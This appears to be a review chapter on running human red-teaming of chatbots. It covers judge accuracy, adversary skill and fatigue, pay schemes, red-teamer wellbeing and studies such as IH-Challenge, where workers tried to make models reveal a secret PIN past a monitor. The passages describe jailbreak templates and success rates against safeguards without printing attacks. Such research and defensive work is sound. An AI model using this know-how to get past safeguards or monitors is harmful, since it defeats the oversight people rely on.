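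Severity also matters when adversaries attack chatbots. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of automated checkers, used human ratings from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance) and counted ratings of 3 or higher as harmful. The raters judged whether the model had tried to comply, so instructions that would not work in practice could still count. The paper cites earlier research that found many apparent successes against chatbots contained invented or useless information. The scale suits a sponsor who wants to know whether a model refuses, but judging how dangerous a response is also requires an expert to assess its content.

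The annotators who wrote questions for the 2022 contest thought that many of their successful questions were unnatural and would probably not help a model in real use. They suggested that platforms score each question for naturalness.

### Language models as checkers

Because human review is slow and expensive, many evaluators now use a language model, called a judge, to decide whether an attack succeeded. Two figures describe a judge's errors: precision, the share of the outputs it flags that are harmful, and recall, the share of harmful outputs that it flags.

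*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared judges with human majority votes on 596 outputs. A classifier built for the task had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974. Three general-purpose language models had precision between 0.81 and 0.94, but their recall ranged from 0.65 to 0.06, so the worst missed 94% of harmful outputs. Adding harmless framing around unchanged harmful text made the general-purpose models reverse their verdicts 57% to 100% of the time.

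A sponsor can correct a reported total of successes by multiplying it by the classifier's precision and dividing by its recall. For the dedicated classifier, 100 flagged outputs would mean about 86 real successes.

However, precision depends on how much of the material is harmful. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested the safeguards of leading chatbots with an evaluator made up of three models. On 600 examples that people had labelled, the evaluator agreed with them 89.0% of the time, wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless outputs, and missed 23.6% of the harmful ones. Those rates imply that about 41% of the examples were harmful and about 96% of the flags were correct. If only 1% of the outputs were harmful, the same error rates would make only 25% of the flags correct. The calculation is the same as in the worked example, with the evaluator's mistakes in place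 of the writers'.

Because the evaluator misses some harmful outputs, Timm and colleagues' count of universal jailbreaks is probably too low. They call a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on more than 75% of the requests in at least one area of misuse. If the evaluator missed 23.6% of harmful outputs in every area, a jailbreak that always worked would score only about 76% on average.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports the bleakest results. It collected 6,642 human labels for outputs that one judge had already flagged as harmful, and tested four other judges on a subset in which half the outputs were truly harmful. On average, they did only slightly better than chance. This test is much harder than the usual one because the first judge had already removed the easy refusals, but a model faces the same test when a sponsor uses it to confirm what another model has flagged. The four judges date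 from 2024, so newer ones may do better.

Asking several judges did not solve the problem, because on some kinds of request they agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. Three of the judges were right 51% to 59% of the time overall, but only 17% to 30% of the time on outputs that all the other judges got wrong.

Persistent attackers benefit from these errors, because every attempt is another chance for the judge to make a mistake. In one comparison, an automated attack that makes up to 10,000 attempts per request appeared to be the most successful, but it came last once the researchers multiplied each success rate by the judge's precision. A person who resubmits variations until a judge marks one as a success has the same advantage.

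The researchers recommend collecting several flagged outputs for each forbidden request. If 30% of flags are correct, one flag means a 30% chance that the model failed, and five independent flags raise the chance of at least one real failure to 83%. People also need to label some flags to estimate the share that are correct. A random sample of 100 usually gives an estimate within about nine percentage points of the true share.

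Models may be more dependable at deciding whether two answers are equivalent. In the physics audit, rule-based graders caused 88 of 130 apparent failures on two benchmarks. On a third benchmark, the grader included a language model and caused 3 of 22. The benchmarks used different questions, so this comparison is only suggestive.

Models can also direct human checkers to the items most likely to be faulty. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) gave each question to several leading models and treated the reference answer as suspect if the models contradicted it, or the question as suspect if they contradicted one another. On four well-known benchmarks, bad questions and labels were more common than the errors developers reported for leading models. The method misses any question on which every model makes the same mistake as the question's writer.

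*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) used a statistical technique from educational testing to flag possibly faulty benchmark items. The technique estimates each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Of the flagged items, 81% had a wrong label or no objective answer, compared with 3% of the rest. With figures like these, a sponsor could spend most of its human checking budget on the flagged items and only sample the others.

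### Near-duplicates

Several successes may be the same idea in different words. Counting each one inflates the error rate, and writers whose pay depends on volume have a reason to reuse a template. *Models in the Loop* treated repetitiveness as a warning sign when monitoring workers. It also removed any source passage that shared a run of eight words with SQuAD, a dataset the target model had trained on. A sponsor can easily run the same filter on submissions, but it will miss paraphrases.

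Timm and colleagues adjusted their cost estimates to account for redundant jailbreaks, and in their average cost across all areas of misuse, they counted a jailbreak that worked in several areas only once. Removing duplicates before the human check reduces the number of judgements needed and prevents one writer's misreading from being counted many times.

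## Skill, teamwork and fatigue among human adversaries

The cost formula uses one success rate for a whole project, but that rate averages over people who differ widely in skill and in how long they keep working. A sponsor who budgets from the average may hire too many weak adversaries.

### A few people do most of the work

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes 38,961 attacks by 324 US crowdworkers on Anthropic's chatbots. About 50 workers made about 80% of the attacks, an average of roughly 620 each. The others averaged fewer than 30.

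Those figures count attempts, so they measure persistence rather than success. Ganguli and colleagues estimated skill separately. They used a scoring model to rate how harmful each chatbot reply was, then a statistical analysis to separate each worker's effect on the ratings from the effects of the chatbot, the crowdwork platform and the harmfulness of the worker's goal. They assigned chatbots at random, so workers could not pick easy targets. Some workers were particularly effective at drawing out harmful replies.

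Persistent workers are not necessarily skilled. Most workers earned a fixed sum for every five conversations, so they could earn more by working faster, and some filled in the same template repeatedly. A sponsor that sets no limit on how long workers continue spends most of its money on those who stay longest.

Recent contests are just as lopsided. In the $40,000 Gray Swan contest, participants averaged about 19 successes, but Dziemian and colleagues found that contributions followed a Pareto distribution, in which a few people account for most of the total. They also looked for templates that worked in several scenarios with only small changes. For each of the four most widely applicable templates, a different participant supplied every example. The most successful template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. Participants chose how much time to spend, so the totals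 still reflect both skill and hours.

*Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) describes a ten-day contest that two cybersecurity companies, HackerOne and Hack The Box, ran in September 2025. Of the 504 people who registered, 217 took part. About 98% of participants solved the introductory challenge, but only about 34% solved the last one, which had several layers of defence. The introductory challenge therefore did little to distinguish stronger participants from weaker ones.

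The contest also shows that a sponsor may need to recruit about twice as many people as it wants. Similarly, some of the 405 people Anthropic invited to test the safeguards in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) never became active. Applicants had described their experience as anything from "new and looking to get started" to "full-time bug-bounty hunters". Such descriptions cost almost nothing to collect, but they are a weaker guide to skill than a trial on the target.

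### What a trial round can save

Every number in this example is invented. Twenty adversaries each earn $30 an hour. Four of them are strong and each produce two validated fooling examples an hour, while the other sixteen each produce one every four hours. The group averages 0.6 examples per person per hour, so each example costs $50 and 600 examples cost $30,000.

Now suppose the sponsor first pays all twenty for a five-hour trial, which costs $3,000 and produces about 60 examples. It then keeps only the four strong adversaries, who need 270 hours, or $8,100, to write the other 540. The total is $11,100, or $18.50 per example, which is 63% cheaper than keeping all twenty. None of the trial's examples are wasted as long as the sponsor wants at least 60.

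The trial has to be long enough to distinguish strong adversaries from weak ones. After one hour, three or four of the strong adversaries would probably have at least one success, but so would three or four of the sixteen weak ones by luck. After five hours, a strong adversary has a 97% chance of at least five successes, and a weak one has less than a 1% chance. If the target were ten times harder to fool, distinguishing them equally well would take fifty hours per person and cost $30,000.

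A very small pilot gives a poor estimate of cost for the same reason. If the sponsor tests three of the twenty at random, there is a 49% chance that none is strong, which gives an estimate of $120 per example, and a 42% chance that exactly one is strong, which gives an estimate of $36. No combination of three people gives the true average of $50.

Real adversaries don't fall neatly into two groups. Some of the best performers in a trial will also have been lucky, and will probably do somewhat worse afterwards. But the saving in this example is large enough to remain even if their results fall well back toward the average.

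A trial predicts later performance best if it uses the real target. Dziemian and colleagues re-ran successful attacks against other models. The 44 that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, the hardest target, worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the easier targets, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. The study compared attacks rather than people, but someone who does well against a weak target may have no attacks that work on a strong one.

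The instructions should also stay the same. Feffer and colleagues ran 22,500 simulated attacks in which a language model played the red-teamer and only the instructions varied. Success rates were higher when the instructions included examples of harm and lower when they included explicit definitions of harm. People may respond differently, but a sponsor who rewrites the instructions after the trial can't assume that the trial's success rates still hold.

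Rehiring only the best adversaries has a drawback that the formula leaves out, because a few people have a limited range of habits. Anthropic's staff found successful kinds of attack that were absent from the crowd's 38,961 attacks. A sponsor who wants varied training data or wants to claim that a model is robust should keep part of the budget for newcomers.

### What each kind of adversary can find

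Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, compared six exercises and found that the risks explored depended on who took part. Crowds worked under tight time limits and concentrated on areas where harmful output was easy to produce, so harder areas may have gone untested. Subject experts had fewer limits and explored different risks in more detail. Organisers usually disclosed what they paid crowds but not what they paid experts.

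The table compares published examples. The costs are what each group charged for different tasks and targets, so they can't be used to judge which group is the better value.

| Adversaries | What they could find | Main limitation | Published cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers (Ganguli and colleagues) | Offensive, violent or unethical replies on many everyday topics | Could not reliably judge technical answers | At least $15 to $19 an hour; about $1.54 per attack |
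| Trained annotators (*Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks*) | Reading errors that require knowledge of language and of how models work | Did worse on unfamiliar subjects | 26 minutes per success working alone; no wage given |
| Security specialists (Zhang and colleagues) | Ways to make an AI agent misuse a bank account | Expensive, and few people have the skills | About $139 an hour; about $52 per success |
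| Subject experts (2024 review) | Specialised risks, such as medical or national-security ones | Few people qualify | Seldom disclosed |

The cost per attack is based on the researchers' estimate that they spent at least $60,000 on crowdworkers. Workers claimed success in about 35% of attacks, so each claimed success cost $4.40. Independent reviewers often disagreed about which attacks had succeeded, so a validated success would cost more.

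Some crowdworkers asked for instructions for making bombs or methamphetamine, and Ganguli and colleagues could not tell whether those workers knew enough to judge the replies. The crowdworkers also submitted no attacks involving computer code, although the chatbots had learned some Python. The researchers suspected that experts would have tried such attacks.

Familiarity with a subject may help even on harmless tasks. The three annotators in *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks* knew more about music, science and technology than about comics, sports and video games. They fooled the model with 11 of 17 questions on the familiar subjects and 14 of 40 on the unfamiliar ones. The passages also differed, as those about sports were often dense lists of facts, which the annotators found harder to work with. They recommend hiring experts for technical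 subjects and crowdworkers for general knowledge.

Expertise can also come from experience. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul, whom employers and others often look down on, for *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*. Participants based their attacks on discrimination they had faced or witnessed, such as parents rejecting a tutor because of the tutor's university. The study had no comparison group of outsiders, so it can't show that the participants found more, or subtler, prejudice than other people would have.

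At the prices in the table, a security specialist costs about eight times as much per hour as a crowdworker. If both can do the task, the specialist is worth hiring only if they find more than eight times as many valid failures per hour. But crowdworkers may find almost no failures in many tasks that involve AI agents or expert knowledge.

### Working alone or in groups

The three annotators, who held postgraduate degrees in linguistics and language processing, also timed themselves working alone, in pairs and all together. They wrote 100 questions against a model that stayed the same throughout. In group sessions, they worked on the questions together at the same time.

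| Group size | Questions | Successes | Person-minutes per success | Minutes on the clock per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 49 | 21 | 25.6 | 25.6 |
| Two | 37 | 19 | 46.3 | 23.1 |
| Three | 14 | 5 | 73.7 | 24.6 |

Person-minutes count everyone's time, so a ten-minute session with two people counts as twenty. The last column divides person-minutes by group size to give the elapsed time. Groups of every size took about the same elapsed time to find a success, so each extra person added a full wage without making the work faster.

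This result is partly arithmetic. People working alone fooled the model with 43% of their questions, so a pair working at the same speed would have had to succeed 86% of the time to produce as much per person-hour. A second opinion is unlikely to help that much. But if one person can fool a model only 1% of the time, a useful idea from a colleague could easily double the success rate.

The study is also too small to settle whether teams are worse. The groups of three had only five successes, and one more or one fewer would have changed their time per success from 74 person-minutes to 61 or 92. The same three people worked in every condition, so their personalities and habits may explain the differences. They didn't assign sessions at random, and group membership changed because they lived in different time zones.

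Practice could also have distorted the comparison. Annotators working alone succeeded 0% of the time in their first session and 44%, 50% and 61% in the next three, while pairs stayed between 57% and 62%. Pairs would look too good if they worked together after learning the task alone, and too bad if they worked together first. The annotators also skipped passages that seemed too hard and did not record how many.

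The paper offers two explanations for the slow groups. First, members privately rated how likely each question was to fool the model, and their ratings agreed only weakly to moderately, so they had much to debate. Second, groups of three were often tired and frustrated by slow progress, and sometimes submitted a question without debating it fully. The times fit this account, since groups of three spent about 9 minutes of clock time per question, compared with 11 for people working alone.

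The annotators nonetheless thought that pairs were almost as efficient as individuals. Pairs were almost as fast, but they cost more in wages for the same work. The annotators found working in pairs more engaging and less tedious, and thought it might reduce burnout. They suggested that people write questions alone and then meet to rank and improve them, which would limit the time for which a sponsor pays two people to do one job.

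### Does success fall as people tire?

Few researchers have measured how an adversary's success rate changes over a session or a contract. One measurement is the annotators' solo rate, which rose over four sessions. Kim and colleagues did not report success rates over time, but they noticed that within a single session, most participants struggled at first and improved markedly after their first success. In both cases, learning seems to have outweighed tiredness early on.

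In larger projects, success rates against unchanged models held roughly level, both for Wallace and colleagues and in the Gray Swan contest. But these rates pool many people. If tired adversaries leave and fresh ones replace them, the pooled rate can stay level while each person's rate falls.

A modest decline from fatigue is also hard to detect. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, red-teamers made about 20 attempts an hour and succeeded 13.3% of the time. If fatigue lowered that rate to 10% by the last hour of a session, a researcher would need about 1,500 attempts from first hours and as many from last hours to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. Those attempts would take about 150 hours, slightly more than the whole study took.

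A sponsor with a long contract can collect this evidence cheaply by recording the time of every attempt, including the failures. It should compare each person's results with their own earlier results, not the group's, on a target that hasn't changed. Otherwise, a decline caused by improvements to the model will look like fatigue.

### What the work does to people

Kim and colleagues made the most detailed measurements of strain. Each participant spent 45 minutes trying to make commercial chatbots such as ChatGPT produce prejudiced statements about people like themselves. Participants judged 52 of their 82 attempts successful, 16 unsuccessful and 14 ambiguous, which is about one success per 17 minutes of a participant's time.

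Afterwards, the participants rated their workload from 1 to 10 on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire. Effort scored highest, at 8.40, followed by mental demand at 7.00. Frustration averaged 5.75, and participants who were more frustrated tended to report a larger rise in negative feelings.

The researchers also measured distress before and after the task. On average, it rose by slightly more than the standard deviation of the individual changes. If those changes followed a bell curve, about six in seven participants ended the session more distressed than they began it. Participants also felt more conscious of stigma and believed that others saw their group less favorably, while their individual self-esteem and positive feelings did not change significantly.

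Succeeding could upset participants. One said they had succeeded "too well that it actually made me angry". Five of the 20 reacted badly enough that the researchers recommended follow-up support. Yet 14 of the 20 thought 45 minutes was too short, and most were willing to take part again.

The study had no control group, so it can't distinguish the effect of attacking a chatbot from the effect of reading insults about one's own group. The researchers also did not follow up with participants, so nobody knows how long the distress lasted. Because the insults were personal, the results may not apply to someone who spends the same 45 minutes trying to make an agent pay the wrong person.

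Ganguli and colleagues got a much more positive result from people who reviewed harmful conversations. On a scale from 0 to 4, reviewers rated feeling upset at 0.31 on average and feeling attentive at 1.73. But the 49 responses came from only 15 people, who chose whether to answer. Reviewers could also preview each conversation and skip it, and they were reading other people's attacks instead of making their own. Informal feedback from the attackers was positive too.

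Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, argue that creating attacks carries a distinct psychological risk. Unlike content moderators, who look at harmful material that already exists, red-teamers have to pose as someone who wants it, draw it out of the model and document it. In interviews and press reports, red-teamers have described guilt, nightmares, intrusive thoughts and symptoms of post-traumatic stress.

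Much of their other evidence comes from neighbouring fields. In one experiment, volunteers gave electric shocks to a virtual character and showed physical signs of stress, although they knew she wasn't real. The reaction was weaker but still present when she communicated only by text. This makes it plausible that red-teamers suffer from harming or provoking something they know is a machine, but it doesn't show how many do, and interviews can't show that either.

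Working conditions can add to the strain. Pendse and colleagues point out that many red-teamers are not full-time employees and may lack benefits that cover mental health care. Confidentiality agreements can also stop them from talking about what they have seen.

### Session length, rotation and support

None of these teams compared session lengths, so a sponsor has to use judgement. For disturbing material, 45 minutes to an hour followed by a real break is a sensible starting point. Participants' wish to continue is not a good reason to drop the limit, because those in the Korean study became more distressed even though most wanted more time. For harmless material, such as trick questions about a passage, the sponsor can use the success rate as a guide to session length.

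Breaks are inexpensive. If a sponsor pays for a ten-minute break after every fifty minutes of work, the wage cost per success rises by 20%, assuming rest doesn't improve people's work. In the invented example, a trial that identifies the strong adversaries saves several times what the breaks cost.

Rotation can mean changing the topic, the task or the person. Ganguli and colleagues encouraged workers to alternate between red-teaming and less harmful work, and to limit their exposure with a personal schedule. Changing topics too often hurts performance, because people seem to do badly on a new topic until their first success. A weekly change would spread the exposure and still leave time to learn. New people cost more at first, but they also find failures that the regular team has stopped looking for.

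Support should begin before the task starts. Kim and colleagues warned applicants about the content and screened out seven who showed signs of trauma. Participants could stop at any time with full pay, and after the task they had a break with an optional meditation video, then a debriefing at the end of the session. The researchers did not test these measures separately, so their results can't show which ones helped.

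Pay matters here mainly because a quota penalizes people for stopping. The content-safety professionals whom Ganguli and colleagues interviewed recommended paying for time instead, and the researchers paid their reviewers this way. They also set up a chat channel where reviewers could talk to one another and to the research team. A sponsor who requires confidentiality can still let red-teamers talk freely to colleagues on the project and to a counsellor.

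Kim and colleagues suggest counting a model's safe replies as successes too, because participants who could succeed only by getting the model to produce insults had mixed feelings about doing well. This costs little if the sponsor already records failed attacks. Pendse and colleagues look to other professions for habits that red-teamers could adopt, such as actors' routines for stepping out of a role.

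Checkers who read the harmful output need the same protection as the people who elicit it. Because distress can appear late, a sponsor should contact both groups some weeks after the contract ends, including anyone who left early. A survey sent only to people who stayed is likely to miss those who found the work hardest.

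## Paying hired adversaries

Pay affects how long adversaries spend on each attempt, which failures they look for and whether they keep trying when the target gets harder to fool. It therefore changes the cost of a validated fooling example and the error rate that a sponsor may report as a measure of robustness.

### Four pay schemes

Sponsors pay hired adversaries in four basic ways, often in combination. The least familiar is the pooled bounty, a sum the sponsor sets aside for one task and splits among the workers who succeed at it.

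| Scheme | What the sponsor pays for | How a worker earns more | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly wage | Time | Work longer | Pays the same for a real effort and a token one |
| Piece rate | Each item submitted | Work faster | Rewards hasty and repetitive submissions |
| Success bonus | Each example that fools the target, ideally after validation | Find the easiest kind of failure and repeat it | Workers may earn almost nothing when failures are rare |
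| Pooled bounty | A share of a fixed sum | Succeed where few others do | Workers can't predict their pay |

### When careful work pays better

Suppose, using invented figures, that a crowdworker earns $0.25 per submission plus a bonus for each validated example that fools the model. A lazy attempt takes one minute and succeeds 2% of the time, while a careful one takes four minutes and succeeds 20% of the time.

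Under a piece rate with no bonus, a lazy worker makes 60 submissions an hour and earns $15, while a careful worker makes 15 and earns $3.75. The lazy worker earns four times as much but produces only 1.2 successes an hour, compared with three for the careful worker.

With a bonus of b dollars, the lazy worker earns 15 + 1.2b an hour and the careful worker earns 3.75 + 3b. The two are equal when 1.8b = 11.25, so careful work pays better only if the bonus exceeds $6.25.

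For other figures, let p be the piece rate. A lazy attempt takes t minutes and succeeds with probability s, and a careful one takes T minutes and succeeds with probability S:

Threshold bonus = p × (T − t) ÷ (S × t − s × T)

The formula works only if its denominator is positive, which means that care has to raise the success rate by a larger factor than it raises the time. In this example a careful attempt takes four times as long, so it has to succeed more than 8% of the time. Otherwise no bonus could make careful work pay better, and the sponsor would have little reason to want careful work, except that it leaves fewer submissions to check.

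### What happens when the target improves

If a harder target halves both success rates, the threshold doubles to $12.50. The table shows hourly earnings before and after the change.

| Bonus per success | Original target: lazy | Original target: careful | Harder target: lazy | Harder target: careful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $15.00 | $3.75 | $15.00 | $3.75 |
| $6.25 | $22.50 | $22.50 | $18.75 | $13.13 |
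| $10.00 | $27.00 | $33.75 | $21.00 | $18.75 |
| $12.50 | $30.00 | $41.25 | $22.50 | $22.50 |

If the sponsor leaves the bonus at $10, workers who want to earn as much as possible will work carefully against the original target but rush against the harder one. Their success rate falls from 20% to 1%, so the harder target looks twenty times as robust when it is only twice as robust. The cost per success, excluding checking, rises from $11.25 to $35. Raising the bonus to $13 would make careful work pay better again and reduce the cost per success to $15.50.

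The sponsor can avoid the problem by dropping the piece rate, which makes hurrying profitable. With a wage of $15 an hour and a bonus of only $2.50, a careful worker earns $22.50 an hour against the original target and a lazy one earns $18. Against the harder target they earn $18.75 and $16.50, so care still pays better. But a worker who makes no attempts still earns $15, so the sponsor has to record activity and dismiss people who do nothing.

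Paying only for successes also removes the reward for hurrying, but it shifts the risk to the worker. At $5 per success, a careful worker averages $15 an hour against the original target and has about a 4% chance of earning nothing in a given hour. That chance rises to 21% if the success rate drops to 10%, and to 86% if it drops to 1%. Few people would accept such terms for long, and the terms may be illegal where a minimum wage applies.

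The calculation assumes that workers know their own success rates and care only about money. But workers need time to learn how often they succeed, and careful work is more tiring, so the bonus may have to be well above the threshold.

### Template spam

The crowdworkers who attacked Anthropic's chatbots behaved much as the calculation predicts. Ganguli and colleagues recruited 307 of their 324 workers through Mechanical Turk and paid them $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations, or $1.50 to $1.90 per conversation. They reported no bonus for success. They estimated that workers earned at least $15 to $19 an hour, assuming two sets an hour, so a worker who finished four sets in an hour would have earned $30 to $38.

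The workers who reused a template had to change only two words each time, and the researchers attribute this practice to the pay. The instructions asked workers to be creative and to describe their plan before each conversation, but doing so did not affect what they earned.

The other 17 workers came from Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and earned $20 an hour. The study did not compare the two pay schemes. The workers chose their own platform, so a gap between the groups might have come from differences between the workers rather than their pay.

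A success bonus doesn't stop template spam, because it rewards any template that works. In the invented example, suppose a careful worker finds an attack that succeeds 20% of the time and can then submit a variation of it every minute. With the $6.25 bonus, the worker would earn $90 an hour for repeating one idea. A sponsor who wants varied failures should pay the full bonus for the first example of each kind and much less for later ones. Someone then has to judge which examples are alike, and workers need to know the payment rule before they start.

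### Paying people to try

Another option is to pay for every valid attempt and add a bonus for success, as *Models in the Loop* did in its adversarial condition. Trying to beat the model slowed those workers by only 8%.

Earlier projects such as *Adversarial NLI* asked writers to keep trying until they fooled the model or reached the limit on tries. Under this rule, each item takes longer as the model improves. When workers may submit questions that don't fool the model, the pace stays fairly steady, but fewer of the questions succeed.

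Money can explain little of why workers in *Models in the Loop* fooled the model more often when they tried to, because a worker who cared only about earnings would have written ordinary questions. Workers earned the 50-cent bonus so rarely that it added less than a cent per question on average, while the extra time spent trying to fool the model was worth about 1.8 cents per question at $15 an hour.

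The workers may have overestimated their chances of a bonus, learned from the model's answers or enjoyed the challenge. The study can't distinguish these explanations, because only workers in the adversarial condition saw the model's answers and could earn the bonus.

### Points in place of money

*Fool Me Twice* (Eisenschlos, Dhingra and colleagues, 2021) built the reward into a multiplayer game. A player read evidence from Wikipedia and wrote a plausible claim. Other players had to identify the false claim in a pair before time ran out. They could give up points to see evidence, so a claim that required more evidence was harder. The researchers found that models could solve fewer of the resulting examples through superficial clues than in other popular datasets for the same task.

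The players were trying to deceive one another, not an AI system. The game shows that competition can motivate people to write difficult examples, but not that those examples are an efficient way to find a particular model's failures. *CommonsenseQA 2.0* (Talmor and colleagues, 2022) is closer to adversarial work, because its players earned points for writing questions that misled an AI opponent. In both projects the game changed the task as well as the reward, so neither shows how much money a project can save by awarding points in place of pay.

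A game also costs money to design, and players may leave when it stops being fun. Hourly pay probably suits a sponsor who needs a fixed number of examples by a deadline.

### A bounty that grows with the number of workers

A sponsor who pays a fixed bonus has to raise it as the target improves, but may not know by how much. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) tried a pooled bounty that adjusts itself. They were testing whether a model follows its developer's instructions when a user tries to override them. In a typical task, the model is given a secret PIN and told never to reveal it. A program can check most such failures, so it is easy to decide whom to pay.

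The researchers hired 127 remote workers across the United States, with qualifications from high school diplomas to doctorates. There were three targets and 19 types of task. Each worker took on ten combinations of a target and a task type, with no task type repeated. Each combination had a bounty of $30 per assigned worker, which the workers who succeeded shared. Most combinations had 17 workers, so the usual bounty was $510. Everyone also received base pay.

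The three targets were GPT-5-Mini, a version of it retrained to resist such attacks, and the retrained version with a monitor. The monitor was a second copy of the model that checked each reply for violations. If it found one, the attack counted as a failure.

| Target | Worker-task pairs | Mean attempts per pair | Pairs that succeeded | Attempts per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 271 | 32.8 | 36.2% | 91 |
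| Retrained version | 265 | 52.4 | 11.7% | 448 |
| Retrained version with monitor | 268 | 43.1 | 7.1% | 607 |

The last column is the mean number of attempts divided by the success rate. The researchers also published success rates per attempt of 1.5%, 0.4% and 0.2%. The first two are higher than the table implies (1.1% and 0.2%), perhaps because the researchers averaged the rates of individual pairs.

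When a target is harder to break, fewer workers share the bounty, so each winner's reward rises without the sponsor having to adjust it, much as the worked example requires. If 17 workers had equal and independent chances of success and split the bounty equally, a winner would receive about $83 on average for breaking GPT-5-Mini, $225 for the retrained version and $300 for the version with the monitor.

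The adjustment has a limit, because a sole winner can't receive more than the full $510. Between the second and third targets, the success rate fell by 39%, while the average award in this calculation rose by only a third. When almost nobody can break a target, the bounty is effectively a fixed prize, and the sponsor would have to increase it.

Guo and colleagues interpret the larger number of attempts against the retrained targets as extra effort. But workers can stop once they succeed, and fewer succeeded early against the harder targets, which may explain part of the increase. Workers made 18% fewer attempts against the target with the monitor than against the same version without it, although beating the monitored target would probably have paid more. Some may have decided that they had little chance and moved on.

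The scheme was also meant to stop workers from sharing successful attacks, because sharing would make individuals look more capable than they are. Under a fixed bonus, helping a colleague doesn't reduce a worker's own pay. Under a pooled bounty, each new winner reduces the other winners' shares, so workers have a reason to keep successful attacks secret. If three people have succeeded, each receives $170, and a fourth winner would reduce that to $127.50.

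The pooled bounty discourages workers from giving attacks away, but two workers who agree to split their earnings can still gain by trading attacks. If two strangers have already succeeded, the pair would earn $170 if only one partner succeeded and $255 if both did.

The sponsor pays at most $30 in bounties per assignment, or $38,100 if all 127 workers received ten assignments. The results cover only 804 of a possible 1,270 pairs, so some workers probably did not finish. If those who left were less skilled, the reported success rates would be higher than the full group would have achieved.

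A pooled bounty suits a sponsor who wants to know how many people can break a target, but it is less suitable for collecting training data because a worker who has succeeded once on a combination has no financial reason to succeed again. Guo and colleagues used the same scheme for all three targets, which makes the comparison between targets fairer. They did not compare the bounty with an hourly wage or a fixed bonus, so the study can't show whether it made people try harder.

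### What past exercises paid, and what they asked for

Feffer and colleagues reviewed 38 red-teaming exercises with human participants and listed twelve that offered money and two that offered something else. The other 24 appear in neither list. Payments ranged from $38 for a short session with students and graduates in South Korea to $2,000 for ten hours of work by cybersecurity professionals. The cybersecurity professionals therefore earned $200 an hour, compared with about $139 for the specialists in *Render Before Reading*, a figure that includes the recruiting company's share.

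Anthropic also appealed to purpose, telling the people testing its safeguards that their work could help safety measures keep up with AI capabilities. Feffer and colleagues conclude that people need pay or purpose as an explicit motive, but they based this on what organisers wrote and did not test it. Their own experiment used language models as attackers, so it could not measure the effect of pay.

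Their results still matter for setting a bonus, because instructions may change how often workers succeed. Simulated attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time with examples of harm in the instructions and 14.4% without them. If examples raised human adversaries' success rates by the same proportion, for lazy and careful attempts alike, the $6.25 threshold in the worked example would fall to about $4.15. Adding examples might then save more than raising the bonus.

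This gap is a weak basis for a budget. The researchers adapted five real sets of instructions, and whether a set included examples depended on its source, so any other difference between the sets could explain part of the gap. The same caution applies to the success rates of 15.1% with definitions of harm and 18.7% without them.

A sponsor who pays for successes should still include definitions, because they tell workers which successes count. Without them, workers may submit more claims, but the sponsor will reject more, and workers who spent an hour on a rejected claim may reasonably feel cheated.

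The topic of an attack also affects how fair a bonus is. When the instructions named a specific harm, simulated attacks succeeded 22.7% of the time for psychological harm and 12.5% for physical harm. If people had the same success rates, a flat bonus would pay nearly twice as much per attempt for psychological harm. Workers who could choose their topics would have reason to avoid physical harm, and the sponsor would learn less about it. Setting a separate bonus for each topic, or assigning topics as Guo and colleagues assigned tasks, would reduce the problem.

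### Whether pay weakens other motives

So far, the remedy for careless work has been to pay for the right thing, but *Economics of Sourcing Human Data* (Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) argues that the payments themselves can do harm. It is a position paper about data collection in general and doesn't discuss red-teaming.

Some researchers argue that people who do a task for pay gradually lose their own interest in it, an effect economists call crowding out. Quality then falls, so the sponsor raises the pay and tightens its controls. Workers respond by looking for the fastest way to satisfy the controls, which may mean asking a chatbot to do the task. The researchers recommend small payments that encourage people to start, and environments that people enjoy for their own sake, such as games.

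Their main experimental evidence is a 1973 study of preschool children who already liked to draw. Some were promised a reward and received it, some received one unexpectedly, and the rest received nothing. Later, when no reward was offered, the children who had expected one spent significantly less time drawing than the others. Their earlier drawings had also been rated slightly lower.

Santy and colleagues offer two explanations from psychology. People may infer their motives from their own behaviour, so someone paid for a task concludes that they do it for the money. Or people may need a sense of choice, and a task that someone else controls through payment feels like an obligation.

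The paper also compares paid platforms with Wikipedia and Reddit, where volunteers produce large amounts of good material. This comparison is weaker evidence, because volunteers choose their subjects and usually write about what they know. Paying them to write about something else would change both the task and their motive.

Only part of this argument applies to hired adversaries. The children drew less after the rewards stopped, but a sponsor who hires people for a two-week contract may not care whether they continue for free. Santy and colleagues also measure quality by naturalness, meaning how closely data reflects what people do in ordinary life. Adversarial examples are deliberately unusual, so naturalness matters less for finding failures, although it still matters for training data.

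They also point out that in much data work nobody can immediately tell whether a worker was careful. In adversarial work, the target's response shows whether an attempt succeeded, provided that someone validates it, so the sponsor can pay for results and monitor effort less closely. Chatbot use is also less of a problem, because a machine-written attack that works still exposes a real failure, though the sponsor may be paying human rates for a program's output.

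The argument is more relevant to adversaries who already enjoy the work. Ganguli and colleagues report that their red team generally enjoyed the task and wanted to make AI systems less harmful, although some workers in the same crowd submitted templates. A worker who would have spent an afternoon on a subtle failure out of curiosity may switch to easy ones once each success pays the same. A flat bonus would favor easy failures even if the worker's interest never faded, so a sponsor would struggle to tell whether the worker had lost interest or was responding to the pay.

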